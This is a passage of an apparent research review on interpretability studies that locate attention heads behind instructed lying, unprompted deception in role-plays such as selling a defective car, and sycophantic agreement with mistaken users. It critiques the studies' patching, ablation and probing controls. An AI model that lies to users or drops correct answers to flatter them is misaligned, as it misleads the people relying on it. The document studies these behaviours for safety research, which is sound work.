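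An accuracy below 5% is good evidence that the model can tell which statements are true. Guessing would get about half of them right, so a model can be wrong this consistently only if it works out the correct answer and then gives the opposite. Campbell and colleagues therefore call a model honest if its accuracy is significantly above chance, and dishonest if it is significantly below.

### Locating the reversal

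To find where the reversal happens, Campbell and colleagues trained a linear probe on each head's output at the last position to predict whether the statement was true. They trained the probes on honest runs and tested them on lying runs, and vice versa. In the early and middle layers, some probes transferred with about 90% accuracy. After about layer 23 of 80, many probes became much less accurate, with some scoring as low as 10%. Accuracy that far below chance means the heads' outputs still encode whether the statement is true, but with the sign reversed between honest and lying runs. The researchers suggest that the model first estimates whether the statement is true and then negates the estimate around layers 19 to 23.

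The probe results fit another explanation equally well. In an honest run, the truth of the statement and the model's coming answer always agree, so a probe trained on honest runs may have learned to detect either. In a lying run they are opposites, so a probe that had learned to detect the coming answer would be wrong nearly every time, even if the model's representation of the truth had not changed. Campbell and colleagues leave open whether the flip concerns truth, intent, the answer tokens or something harder to interpret.

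Patching identified the same layers. The team patched all the heads in five consecutive layers at once, at the last 25 positions, and repeated this for other five-layer blocks across the network. Patching layers 19 to 23 had the largest effect, raising accuracy on scientific facts from about 2% to 63%. A third method, concept erasure, removes the information in the activations that a linear classifier could use to tell true statements from false ones. Campbell and colleagues report that all three methods identified the same five layers, although erasure also had a marked effect at layers 25 to 29.

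These layers don't directly write the answer to the output. The team measured how far each layer's attention directly moved the logits towards the right or wrong answer, and found almost no effect before layer 40. Most of the effect came between layers 45 and 75. Later layers therefore still have to turn what the patched heads write into "True" or "False".

### From 320 heads to 46

Campbell and colleagues ran their leave-one-out search over the 320 heads in layers 19 to 23, using 50 statements about scientific facts. Leaving out a single head usually didn't change the accuracy, but leaving out any one of 46 heads lowered it. Each statement counts for two percentage points of accuracy, so a head could be one of the 46 by changing a single answer, but not if it only shifted the logits.

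On the full set of scientific facts, patching the 46 heads gave 83.0% correct answers, while patching all 320 gave about 64%. Some of the other 274 heads may counteract the patch, since leaving out certain heads had raised the accuracy. Campbell and colleagues also suggest that copying so many irrelevant outputs may add noise.

### Other instructions and other subjects

They then kept the 46 heads and changed the lying instruction, the prefix and the subject. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after the patch. The patch replaces the heads' outputs in a lying run with those from an honest run, or the reverse.

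| Lying instruction | Patched run | Facts | Cities | Companies | Animals | Inventions | Elements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Deceitful" AI (used in the search) | Lying | 4.4 → 83.0 | 4.5 → 68.8 | 3.1 → 72.1 | 5.1 → 63.5 | 19.7 → 40.2 | 15.1 → 46.0 |
| | Honest | 96.2 → 19.5 | 83.9 → 48.2 | 98.4 → 9.3 | 89.9 → 13.1 | 81.1 → 35.4 | 64.8 → 40.0 |
| Answer in a "lying manner" (new prefix) | Lying | 2.5 → 98.1 | 2.7 → 99.1 | 0.8 → 98.4 | 5.8 → 94.2 | 7.9 → 89.0 | 19.4 → 91.4 |
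| | Honest | 99.4 → 32.7 | 99.1 → 41.1 | 98.4 → 79.1 | 97.8 → 59.1 | 93.7 → 65.4 | 89.2 → 64.0 |
| Answer in a "deceptive manner" | Lying | 8.2 → 88.7 | 10.7 → 75.9 | 2.3 → 97.7 | 24.1 → 76.6 | 14.2 → 61.4 | 30.2 → 54.0 |
| | Honest | 96.2 → 71.1 | 83.9 → 75.9 | 98.4 → 95.3 | 89.8 → 62.8 | 81.1 → 85.0 | 64.8 → 71.9 |
| Answer in an "inaccurate manner" | Lying | 2.5 → 44.0 | 5.4 → 52.7 | 3.1 → 29.5 | 7.3 → 39.4 | 11.8 → 35.4 | 29.5 → 36.0 |

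With the instruction used in the search, patching raised average accuracy on the five new subjects from 9.5% to 58.1%, compared with 83.6% for the honest runs. The patch worked better with some instructions that were not used in the search. In the "lying manner" rows, it brought accuracy nearly up to the honest level, but this was partly due to the new prefix. With the old prefix, accuracy under the same instruction was 88.1% on scientific facts but only 49.6% on both inventions and elements. The patch was weakest when the prompt asked for "inaccurate" answers.

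The low scores on elements and inventions have different causes. On elements, the honest run was right only 64.8% of the time, and the patch closed 62% of the gap between the lying and honest runs. Another prefix raised the model's accuracy to 89.2%, so the honest run's errors weren't mainly due to missing knowledge. On inventions, the honest run did well, but the patch closed only a third of the gap.

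With the "deceptive manner" instruction, pasting the 46 heads' honest outputs into the lying run raised accuracy on companies from 2.3% to 97.7%. The reverse patch, which pasted their lying outputs into the honest run, lowered it only from 98.4% to 95.3%, and on inventions and elements it raised accuracy. Since the heads' lying outputs were not enough to make the model lie under this instruction, the lie must also depend on something the patch left alone, perhaps other heads or the earlier positions where the instruction appears.

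### Why 50% is not honesty

Campbell and colleagues count any patched accuracy above 50% as significant recovery. By that standard, the patch succeeded in 96 of 126 combinations of instruction, prefix and subject, excluding one instruction that hardly made the model lie. But a lying model starts near 0% accuracy, so a patch that merely damages the model also raises its accuracy towards 50%. A model that always answers "False" scores about 50% too. Only a score well above 50% shows that the model is using the truth to answer correctly.

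The published percentages are consistent with a set of 127 statements about inventions. If the set is that size, the patched model's 40.2% accuracy is more than two standard errors below chance, so by the study's own criterion the model is still dishonest on this subject. Its 46.0% accuracy on elements cannot be distinguished from guessing. Separate accuracies for true and false statements would show whether the model always gives the same answer, but Campbell and colleagues report them only for unpatched prompts.

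Models told to lie often score near 50% even without a patch. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) told seven models to assess statements incorrectly. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct complied on simple affirmative statements, answering 10% correctly. Gemma-2-2B scored between 49% and 57% on all seven datasets, including 50.00% on comparisons of numbers. Mistral-7B still answered 92% of the simple statements correctly. By the paper's own figures, several models mostly failed to follow the instruction, although Long and colleagues write that all of them readily follow deceptive instructions.

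Something similar happened with the third system prompt on Campbell and colleagues' list, which tells the model to output "True" if a statement is false and "False" if it is true, without mentioning lying. The unpatched model largely ignored this instruction and was right on 81% to 91% of the scientific facts, depending on the prefix. The patch raised this to between 92% and 99%, but there was little lying to suppress. A model that followed the instruction would have made a useful test. If the patch had restored its right answers, that would have suggested that the heads handle any reversal of an answer, not only a deceitful one.

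### Why the last position is not enough

The number of patched positions makes a large difference. For scientific facts and the instruction used in the search, the results were:

| Positions patched, counted from the end | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 4.4% |
| Last 1 | 8.8% |
| Last 5 | 35.2% |
| Last 10 | 35.2% |
| Last 15 | 70.4% |
| Last 20 | 81.1% |
| Last 25 | 83.0% |
| Last 30 | 83.0% |

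The most likely reason is that later layers undo a patch at the last position. If only that position receives honest outputs, earlier positions keep their states from the lying run, and heads in the more than 50 later layers can copy those states forward.

The prefix takes up roughly the last dozen tokens, so the 25 positions extend back into the statement itself. Accuracy rises most as the number of positions increases from 1 to 5 and from 10 to 15. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the model evaluates the statement or processes the instruction at these positions. Much of the heads' effect therefore seems to occur before the model has to answer.

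### What the patch could have carried

A patch from an honest run on the same statement could carry over the right answer. Suppose both runs contain the statement "Gold is a metal". By layer 23 of the honest run, the head outputs may already represent "the answer is True". Pasting them into the lying run would then produce a correct reply without changing the model's tendency to lie. Campbell and colleagues do not state whether both runs used the same statement, but their code documentation suggests they did, because a patching run takes a set of prompts and a single source of data. Patching from an honest run on a different statement would separate the answer from a disposition to be honest, but their study has no such control.

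The headline score of 83.0% also mixes selection and test data. It covers the full set of scientific facts, probably 159 statements, including the 50 used to choose the heads. Even if the patched model got all 50 right, it must have got 82 of the other 109 right, or 75%, so the overlap can explain only a small part of the result. The other five subjects and the other instructions have no such overlap, but their lower scores also reflect the change of material.

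Campbell and colleagues do not report a control in which they patched randomly chosen heads. They did compare blocks of 320 heads in different parts of the network and found one more effective than the rest, which partly makes up for this. But they did not compare the 46 heads with 46 others from the same five layers, so it is unknown how much better the chosen set is. Disrupting the model could by itself explain a score near 50%, but could hardly explain the 98% in some cells.

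### Removing heads instead of replacing them

If researchers set heads to zero, they avoid the problem of an imported answer, because no donor run is involved. Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, used this method on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They asked for one-word answers to questions such as "What is the capital of Australia?" and told the model to lie. They defined

P(lying) = 1 − P(right answer | instruction to lie)

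and P(hallucination) in the same way but without the instruction, so that it measures ordinary error. They chose questions on which P(hallucination) was below 0.1 and P(lying) above 0.9.

A greedy search then selected heads to set to zero, one at a time. With 12 of the model's 1,024 heads zeroed, P(lying) fell to about the level of P(hallucination).

This is stronger evidence than the patch on the larger model in two respects. The model had to find the right answer by itself, and because the questions are open-ended, damaging the model would rarely be enough to produce that answer. But the search compared about 12,000 sets of heads, and Huan and colleagues report no test on held-out questions. They also report no random-head control, though its absence matters less here than with true-or-false questions.

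The 12 heads may only transmit the instruction to lie. Huan and colleagues also studied the chat-format tokens between the user's question and the reply. At these tokens, the model takes in the subject of the question around layer 10 and words such as "lie" around layers 11 and 12. It then gathers the result at the last token around layer 13. Blocking any of these steps made the model worse at lying. If the 12 heads are part of this process, then without them the model answers as though it had not been asked to lie.

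Huan and colleagues conclude that the model uses these tokens specifically for lying, because intervening on them had little effect when the model answered truthfully. But the truthful prompts contained no instruction to change the answer. A better comparison would be an instruction that changes the answer without asking for a lie, such as a request for the capital of a neighbouring country.

They also write that the effect of removing heads generalises to longer and more complex scenarios, including conversations, but their only evidence is one question with a reply of a few sentences. Asked for made-up answers about Jeff Bezos, the unmodified model described a line cook from New Orleans. With 20 heads set to zero, instead of 12, it described the founder of Amazon. The study does include conversations of several turns, in which the model plays a salesperson, but there the team used steering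 vectors instead of removing heads. They also used steering in their test of general knowledge, in which accuracy fell only from 61.3% to 59.7%. Neither result shows how removing the 12 heads affects conversations or other abilities.

Huan and colleagues found similarly isolated heads in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but tested them only one at a time.

### Truth directions that rotate

In *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) re-examined the reversal that Campbell and colleagues had seen with probes. In every layer, they averaged the residual stream over true statements and over false ones, and called the difference the factuality direction. They did this once with an honest prompt and once with a lying prompt. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the two directions are nearly parallel in the early layers, start to separate around layer 9, and become nearly opposite in later layers.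 The pattern held across most of the 156 wordings of the instruction to lie, and was weaker when the model failed to lie.

But a similar rotation also occurs in a task that doesn't involve lying. Yang and colleagues described two people, Alice and Bob, who face each other across a table with a plant on Alice's left. When they asked which side Bob sees the plant on, the direction that separates left from right rotated in much the same way. They take this as a sign of a general mechanism for transforming what the model represents. In both tasks, though, the correct output is the opposite of the one in the comparison run, so the later direction may again represent the answer the model is about to give.

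Yang and colleagues then looked for the heads responsible by doing the reverse of a suppression patch. They replaced head outputs in honest runs with the average outputs from lying runs, and measured how far the logit difference moved towards the wrong answer. A few heads, mostly in layers 13 to 15, accounted for most of the effect, while patching the same number of random heads had almost no effect. As they patched more of the top heads, the shift in the answer and the rotation of the factuality direction grew together. They conclude that the two probably have a common cause, not that the rotation makes the model lie.

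The patched-in values are averages over equal numbers of true and false statements, so they cannot contain the answer to any one statement, and these heads could not have imported a specific wrong answer. However, patching in an average also erases whatever the heads had computed about the current statement, and that alone could weaken the model's preference for the right answer. Patching in averages from honest runs would show how much of the shift comes from this loss.

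Three groups studying Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct identified nearly the same layers. Huan and colleagues found that lying depends most on layers 10 to 15, and Yang and colleagues found the most influential heads in layers 13 to 15. Instead of patching, Long and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. For statements about cities, the features active under honest and deceptive instructions diverged most sharply around layers 10 to 15. This agreement makes it unlikely that the result is an artifact of one method. However, all three studies relied on explicit instructions, so these could be the layers where the model applies an instruction to an answer it has already found.

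### Lies without an instruction

Yang and colleagues also studied lies that no prompt asked for. They gave the model roles, such as a salesperson or a legal assistant, in which it would gain from misleading a client, and it sometimes lied to reach its goal. The factuality direction rotated in these role-plays too. To compare the two settings, they trained a classifier to distinguish three kinds of run by the path of the activations through the layers. It was right 68% of the time when trained on instructed lying and tested on the role-plays, and 76% of the time when trained on the role-plays and tested on instructed lying, compared with 33% by chance. The two kinds of lying evidently affect the activations in related ways. Yang and colleagues did not patch any heads in the role-plays, so their study doesn't show that the heads in layers 13 to 15 cause these lies too.

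Merrill and Srivastava (2026), in *The Point of No Return*, patched heads in models that deceived without being told to, and used more controls than the earlier studies. They tested four reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, in five situations where deceiving someone gives an advantage: a card game with bluffing, a maze in which a guide earns money per instruction, investment advice on commission, the sale of a defective car, and a negotiation over a job offer. At many points in each chain of reasoning, they sampled 50 continuations and counted how many ended in deception. They treated the model as having committed to deception when a single sentence raised that share by more than 30 percentage points.

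For each deceptive sentence, the researchers took an honest alternative that continued the same text, and replaced the deceptive sentence's head outputs with those from the honest one. They chose which heads to patch by attribution patching on the card game alone. The sets ranged from 8 heads in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model (0.8% of its heads) to 128 in GPT-OSS-20B (8.3%). In the four other situations, the patch reduced the deceptive sentence's average probability per token by 30.7% to 77.3%, depending on the model. Patching random heads, including ones from the same layers, typically reduced it by less than 15%, though by about 27% in GPT-OSS-20B. Patching in outputs from unrelated deceptive sentences also had less effect than using the honest ones.

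These controls make disturbance an unlikely explanation, and the four new situations provide the held-out test that Huan and colleagues' study lacks. It is still unclear what the patch carries. Each honest donor continued the same text as the deceptive sentence, so its outputs may have carried the content of one particular honest sentence. Honest donors from unrelated texts would have tested this. Some labels are also rough. In the maze, any move off the shortest path counts as deceptive, even if it is a mistake.

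Making a deceptive sentence less probable does not guarantee a more honest outcome, because the model can return to the deception later in its reasoning. Merrill and Srivastava measured outcomes only with steering, in one 7-billion-parameter model. They derived a direction from the heads chosen on the card game and added it while the model wrote its next 50 tokens. On average, the share of continuations that ended in deception fell from 63.0% to 51.9%.

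Instructed lying may also share heads with a more common fault, agreeing with a mistaken user. In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) ranked the heads of seven models by how much each head's output changes under each behaviour, and found that between 25% and 74% of the top heads for instructed lying were also top heads for agreeing.

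## Which heads make a model agree with a mistaken user, and why do studies disagree?

Researchers have found two kinds of heads that affect whether a model agrees with a mistaken user. Some pass on the user's stated opinion, and replacing their outputs makes the model agree less. Others respond to whether the user's claim is false, and silencing them made one model agree far more often. Which kind researchers find depends mainly on the two prompts they compare.

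### What counts as sycophantic agreement

Sycophantic agreement means giving up a correct answer to match a user's mistaken opinion. This definition excludes flattery and ignorance. A model that never learned the capital of Australia isn't deferring to the user when it accepts "Sydney". *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) therefore limits its sycophancy data to facts that a model judges correctly. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) pairs cases in which the model changed its earlier answer to the one the user preferred with cases in which it kept its answer.

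In the standard set-up, a researcher keeps only the questions that the model answers correctly when no opinion is given, then adds a sentence such as "I believe the answer is (B)", where B is wrong. If the model now answers B, the run without the opinion is the donor and the run with it is the recipient.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, gave seven models multiple-choice questions from the exam benchmark MMLU, each preceded by a user's wrong opinion. The models chose the user's answer 63.7% of the time on average (range 46.6% to 95.1%). These rates include questions the models would have got wrong anyway. The team then used the logit lens, which converts the residual stream at an intermediate layer into logits as though that layer were the last. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the user's answer became the highest-scoring option around layer 19 of 32.

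To test causation, the team replaced the state of a whole layer with the state from the run without an opinion. Agreement fell by 36%, and the reverse patch raised it to 47%. However, they patched layer 32, the last layer, after which the model only converts the state into logits. The patch therefore replaces a finished answer and can't show how the opinion produced it.

### Three runs of the same question

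Chen and colleagues patched single heads and added a control that separates the opinion from the answer. They took 2,476 MMLU questions from 15 subjects in science, medicine and engineering, and wrote three prompts for each. Suppose that the right answer is (D), helium, and that (B) is hydrogen:

- The plain prompt contains only the question and its four options. The model answers D.
- In the deceptive prompt, the user adds "I believe the answer is (B)". The model answers B.
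- The label-swapped prompt contains no opinion, but B and D trade places while the texts stay where they are. The model answers B, which is right, because B now stands for helium.

The answer changes from D to B in both altered runs. A head that helps pick out the answer letter should matter in both, but a head that carries the opinion should matter only in the deceptive run.

Before patching, Chen and colleagues removed every question on which the model failed to follow the right answer when they swapped letters or texts. On 32.8% of the remaining questions, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct flipped its answer when the user endorsed at least one of the three wrong options. For each of these questions, the team used the wrong option that had the largest effect on the model. The sycophancy rate in their sample is 100% by construction, and their results describe cases where the model is easiest to mislead.

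They first patched the whole residual stream at the last token, one layer at a time, with the plain run as donor. With the label-swapped run as recipient, recovery stayed near zero up to layer 16 and jumped at layer 17, but with the deceptive run as recipient, it began to rise around layer 12. So whatever causes the wrong answer reaches the last position several layers before the model retrieves an answer. The logit lens supports this timing, since the right answer's share of the probability in the plain run was still 0.23 at layer 16, close to the 0.25 expected by chance.

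Patching single heads showed the same division. From layer 17 on, heads that mattered for one change also mattered for the other (r = 0.85). Chen and colleagues call the strongest of these answer-retrieval heads. In earlier layers the two effects were only weakly related (r = 0.26), and a few heads, which the team calls opinion heads, had a large effect only in the deceptive run.

Linear probes on the heads' outputs support these names. The outputs of opinion heads strongly predicted the user's answer in the deceptive run, but predicted neither answer well in the plain run. The outputs of answer-retrieval heads predicted whichever answer the model was about to give. Since the opinion heads' plain-run outputs contain little information about the right answer, patching them into the deceptive run can hardly supply it. More probably, the patch removes the user's opinion, and later heads then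 retrieve the right answer.

### How few heads are enough

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, patching the four strongest opinion heads lowered the sycophancy rate from 100% to 13.5%, and patching more of them changed little. The signal was more spread out in the other two models. The table also gives the effects, in percentage points, of setting a single opinion head to zero.

| Model | Heads patched | Sycophancy after the patch | Largest gain in accuracy despite the opinion, one head zeroed | Largest loss of plain accuracy, one head zeroed |
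|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4 | 13.5% | 44 | 6 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 10 | 18.6% | 16.0 | 4.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 10 | 23.0% | 17.8 | 5.3 |

With 20 heads, the figure for Gemma fell further, to 13.1%. Chen and colleagues don't describe a separate set of questions for this test, so chance in how the heads were selected may account for some of the drop, but it could explain little of an effect this large from four heads. The sycophancy rate counts only the answer that the user named, so it could in principle fall because the model gave other wrong answers. But accuracy rose when a head was zeroed, so at least many of the new answers were right.

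The team also tested whether an opinion head passes on the user's answer itself ("hydrogen") or only a reference that later layers use to look up that answer in the prompt. They copied head outputs between unrelated trivia questions, each with its own wrong opinion. Copying the outputs of answer-retrieval heads made the donor question's wrong answer considerably more likely in the recipient run, while copying those of opinion heads had about a fifth of that effect. Chen and colleagues conclude that opinion heads mainly carry a reference, which loses its meaning in another prompt. The effect might also be weaker because the outputs of early heads pass through more layers before they reach the logits.

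In *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) found a related division of labour with longer texts. Their prompts contain a passage arguing for a wrong option, and the donor prompts have a neutral sentence in its place. In Llama-3, the strongest effect came from head 24 in layer 17, the layer where answer retrieval begins in Chen and colleagues' study. This head copies whichever option it attends to. Patching its full output raised the probability of the right option by 47.28 percentage points on average. Patching only its attention weights raised it by 42.10 points, so the passage works mainly by changing which option the head attends to.

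In Sun and colleagues' study, shallower heads attend to persuasive keywords in the passage and alter a feature at the option tokens that attracts the later head's attention. Chen and colleagues' opinion heads instead write to the last token of the prompt. The position of the misleading text may explain the difference. Sun and colleagues put the passage before the options, so the option tokens can attend to it. An opinion placed after the options couldn't affect the option tokens, because attention only moves information forward.

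### Other wordings, and "Are you sure?"

Opinion heads could be specific to one wording, so Chen and colleagues repeated the search with other prompts and compared the effects of the early heads.

| What the user does | Correlation with the original effects | Top ten heads shared |
|---|---|---|
| Names a wrong answer to an open question, without options | 0.85 | 8 |
| Rejects the model's first answer and names another | 0.73 | 8 |
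| Describes the wrong option without using its words | 0.86 | 8 |
| Says "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" | 0.27 | 4 |

The third of these tests is the most informative about what the heads respond to. The user describes hydrogen as the lightest and most abundant element instead of naming it, so the prompt shares no content words with the option. This test shows that the heads don't just copy a letter or word that occurs twice.

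When the user asks "Are you sure?" without proposing an answer, the list of heads differs from the list for stated opinions. The lists share four heads out of ten, far more than the 0.2 expected by chance among the 544 heads in layers 0 to 16, so the two mechanisms partly overlap. But some heads that matter only under this kind of pushback strongly encode the model's first, correct answer. Chen and colleagues infer that these heads suppress it. Patching shows that the heads contribute to the change of answer, and probing shows what information they carry, but neither measures suppression directly. There is also less evidence than for stated opinions, because Gemma changed its answer in response to doubt alone on only 0.8% of questions, which left 12 usable examples, too few for patching.

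Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, used steering to study the same kind of pushback. They trained a probe on each head to distinguish conversations in which the model gave in from those in which it stood firm, then steered the heads with the most accurate probes away from giving in. The share of initially correct answers that became wrong fell from 40.7% to 34.4% in Gemma-3-4B, and from 51.7% to 25.0% in Llama-3.2-3B. Steering the attention heads in random directions gave 45.1% in Gemma and 42.7% in Llama, so about a third of the drop in Llama could come from disturbing the heads in any direction.

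The steering transferred unevenly to other questions. On MMLU, it lowered Llama's rate from 63.9% to 58.8%, while a system prompt asking the model to stay truthful gave 58.3%. Genadi and colleagues also found that the chosen heads attend to the user's doubt and to the model's own apology, so some of these heads may respond to a concession the model has already begun to make.

### Heads that respond to a false claim

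Pandey compared two prompts that both contain the user's opinion. In each, the user gives an answer to a trivia question, beginning "I believe the answer to", and asks "Am I correct?" The answer is wrong in one prompt and right in the other. In a second comparison, the model judges whether an isolated statement is true or false. Pandey calls this comparison "lying", although no one lies in it, and uses the word for a signal that separates false statements from true ones.

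For each comparison, Pandey scored every head by how much its average contribution to the residual stream changes:

score = ‖(z̄_false − z̄_true)W‖

Here z̄ is the head's average output over each kind of prompt, and W is its block of the output projection. The score takes little compute, but it measures only how much a head's output changes, not whether the change affects the answer. In a model with N heads, Pandey took the top √N heads for each comparison and counted how many were on both lists.

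Across twelve models from five companies, with 208 to 5,120 heads each, the lists shared between 40% and 87% of their heads (median 67%). Random lists would share about one head. The lists for Gemma-2-2B shared 13 of 15 heads, and those for Llama-3.1-70B shared 57 of 72. When Pandey replaced the true-or-false task with one that doesn't require judging correctness, the overlap in Gemma-2-2B fell to 5 of 15. Some overlap therefore occurs between any two tasks, but most of it here seems tied to judging whether something is correct.

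Pandey set four criteria for a head to belong to a circuit shared by both tasks:

1. The head ranks near the top in both comparisons, with different facts in each.
2. It writes in similar directions in both.
3. Patching confirms that it affects the output.
4. It affects the model's behaviour, which Pandey assessed separately because the largest models did not pass every test.

Support for the second and third criteria varies between models. Among the 20 strongest heads, the average cosine between the two directions ranged from 0.43 to 0.81 (1 means identical and 0 unrelated), and in several models a few heads wrote in opposing directions. Pandey also patched heads one by one instead of scoring the change in their outputs. With patching, the top-15 lists shared 10 heads in Gemma-2-2B and 11 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only 3 in Llama-3.1-8B, where the lists based on output changes had shared 21 of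 32.

In Gemma-2-2B, the 13 shared heads reduce agreement with mistaken users. Setting them to zero raised the agreement rate from 28% to 81%, while accuracy on isolated statements barely changed, from 69% to 70%. The shared heads moved the logit difference by 3.91, compared with only 0.61 for random heads with equally large output weights.

Pandey concludes that the heads control deference, not knowledge. But if the same heads supply the signal that an isolated statement is false, silencing them should have made the model worse at recognising false statements. Perhaps other heads can supply that signal when no user is pressing an opinion. Or silencing the heads may simply make the model more likely to say "yes". The rate of agreement with users who are right would help decide between these explanations, but the reported figures cover only mistaken users.

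Qwen3-8B responded in the opposite way. It agreed with every mistaken user before the intervention, and silencing its 25 shared heads lowered the rate of agreement by 61 percentage points. Its accuracy on isolated statements was 50% before and after, no better than guessing, so this figure can't show that the model's knowledge was intact.

### The failed test at 70 billion parameters

Pandey patched the shared heads' outputs from runs with a right opinion into runs with a wrong one to test whether the heads are sufficient, and mean-ablated the heads to test whether they are necessary. The figures in brackets are for random heads, and positive values mean an effect in the predicted direction.

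| Model | Patching the shared heads | Mean-ablating the shared heads |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 19.4% (1.0%) | 12.9% (0.5%) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 13.1% (0.7%) | −5.2% (0.1%) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.2% (−3.4%) | −20.1% (−3.4%) |

In the two largest models, patching the heads moved the output more than patching random heads did, which is all that "sufficient" means here, but it closed only about 13% of the gap. The necessity test failed in both models. Mean ablation changed how often Llama-3.1-70B agreed with mistaken users by 3.5 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −10 to +17.

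Pandey attributes the failure to redundancy, since the 57 heads make up only 1.1% of the model and other components may take over their function. The small share doesn't explain the failure by itself, since Chen and colleagues changed most answers in a smaller model with 0.4% of its heads. The score may also have selected heads whose outputs differ between true and false claims but have little effect on the reply. The failed test doesn't distinguish between these possibilities.

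### Why the contrast decides which heads appear

Intervening on a few heads had opposite effects in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, making one model agree more with the user and the other agree less. These results need not conflict, because the two comparisons pick out different information. Suppose that one head adds 6 to the logit of whatever answer the user names, and that another subtracts 2 if that answer is false. If the user names a false answer, its logit rises by 4 overall, and the model agrees with the user.

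The two methods find different heads because they compare different runs. Chen and colleagues compare a run that has an opinion with one that has none. Patching the first head removes the 6 it adds to agreement, so the model agrees less and the head gets a high recovery score. Patching the second head removes the 2 it subtracts from agreement, so its recovery is negative and it will not appear on a list of the heads with the highest recovery. Pandey compares a wrong opinion with a right one. The first head scores zero because it adds 6 in both cases, while the second gets a high score because its output changes.

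| Study | What the researchers compare | What the chosen heads seem to carry | Effect of the intervention on agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | A wrong opinion and no opinion | The user's opinion | Falls |
| Sun and colleagues | A persuasive passage and a neutral sentence | The selected option | Falls |
| Genadi and colleagues | Giving in to doubt and standing firm | The user's doubt or the model's concession | Falls |
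| Pandey | A wrong opinion and a right one | Whether the claim is false | Rises in Gemma-2-2B, falls in Qwen3-8B |

Chen and colleagues give much the same explanation, that Pandey's heads probably reflect truthfulness and not opinion. This is still an inference, because although both studies include a version of Llama-3.1-8B, neither ran both comparisons on it to see whether the two lists of heads differ. The studies also rank heads differently, Pandey by how much their output changes and Chen and colleagues by how much a patch changes the answer. The tasks differ too, since answering "Am I correct?" means judging a claim, while answering a multiple-choice question means choosing among four options.

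Studies also disagree about the directions in which heads write. Genadi and colleagues found that only 32% of their top heads were also top heads for a known "truthful" direction, and that the two sets of probe weights pointed in slightly opposing directions (average cosine −0.22). Steering along the truthful direction improved accuracy but hardly changed how often the model gave in to the user. Pandey attributes the limited overlap to differences between the prompts.

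Probes that separate true from false statements also transfer poorly to the data of *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, where Pandey reports an AUROC of only 0.59 to 0.62. AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 means guessing. Pandey's probe, trained on user claims and tested on isolated statements, reached 0.83 in Gemma-2-2B. The choice of data could explain this gap, because Pandey's probe separates wrong claims from right ones, while the low-scoring probes had to separate answers that the model abandoned from answers that it kept. This is simpler than the explanation offered, which is that a difference of averages captures what the tasks share, while a fully trained classifier also picks up features of one task. That explanation also fits poorly with the appendix that reports the 0.83, which describes the probe as a trained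 classifier on the full residual stream.

The influence of expertise depends on the prompt. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, users who called themselves beginners were about as persuasive as those who called themselves experts. In *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026) instead followed a medical question with a wrong answer attributed to a third person. When that person was a board-certified physician, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell to 15% on questions it had answered correctly, but the same wrong answer from a first-year student had almost no effect.

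### What changes when training reduces sycophancy

Pandey also compared Llama-3.1-70B with Llama-3.3-70B, which has the same base weights but newer post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The older model agreed with mistaken users 39% of the time and the newer one did so 3.5% of the time, but the number of shared heads fell only from 57 to 51 of 72.

Pandey then took the direction that separates wrong opinions from right ones and removed the component along it from the residual stream. Agreement rose by 10.5 percentage points in the older model and by 27 in the newer one. The newer model started from a lower rate of agreement, but that doesn't fully explain the difference, since its odds of agreement grew about 12-fold, compared with about 1.5-fold in the older model. The newer model therefore seems to rely more on this signal when it contradicts users.

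A second pair of models changed in the other direction. Zephyr-7B, a retrained version of Mistral-7B, is 3.6 times as sycophantic as the original, but the correlation between its two head rankings was within 0.002 of Mistral-7B's.

Pandey trained Mistral-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B-IT with direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of responses and makes the preferred one more likely. Half of the 1,000 pairs rewarded the model for correcting a mistaken user, and half for agreeing with a user who was right. Pandey also trained control copies on the same prompts with the preferences shuffled. With the unshuffled preferences, agreement with mistaken users fell from 28% to 2% in Mistral and from 52% to 28% in Gemma. The AUROC of probes trained on user claims and tested on isolated statements barely changed, from 0.844 to 0.836 in Mistral and from 0.674 to 0.648 in Gemma.

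Pandey reads these results as evidence that training masks the circuit without removing it. The signal that persisted distinguishes false claims from true ones. A model needs this signal to correct mistaken users and agree with the others, so successful training should leave it in place. A persistent tendency to agree would be worrying, but looking for one would require checking whether the opinion heads persist, and Pandey's comparison cannot detect those heads.

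Chen and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-8B before and after instruction tuning. Seven of the ten strongest opinion heads were the same in both versions. The tuned model's top ten had an average recovery of 0.116, compared with 0.051 for the same heads in the base model. The effect of the answer-retrieval heads stayed at about 0.12. In this model, post-training seems to have strengthened an influence that stated opinions already had. No one has yet measured the same heads before and after training that reduces sycophancy.

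### Do models "register the error and agree anyway"?

Pandey concludes that sycophantic models "register the error and agree anyway". To show that they register the error, Pandey would need to find a signal of falsehood in the runs where the model agrees. But Pandey averages over all prompts with a wrong opinion, and most models disagreed with the user in most of these runs. Gemma-2-2B disagreed 72% of the time and Llama-3.3-70B 96.5% of the time, so the signal may come mostly from runs where the model disagreed. Pandey also doesn't describe removing questions the model can't answer, so the model may sometimes agree because it doesn't know the answer.

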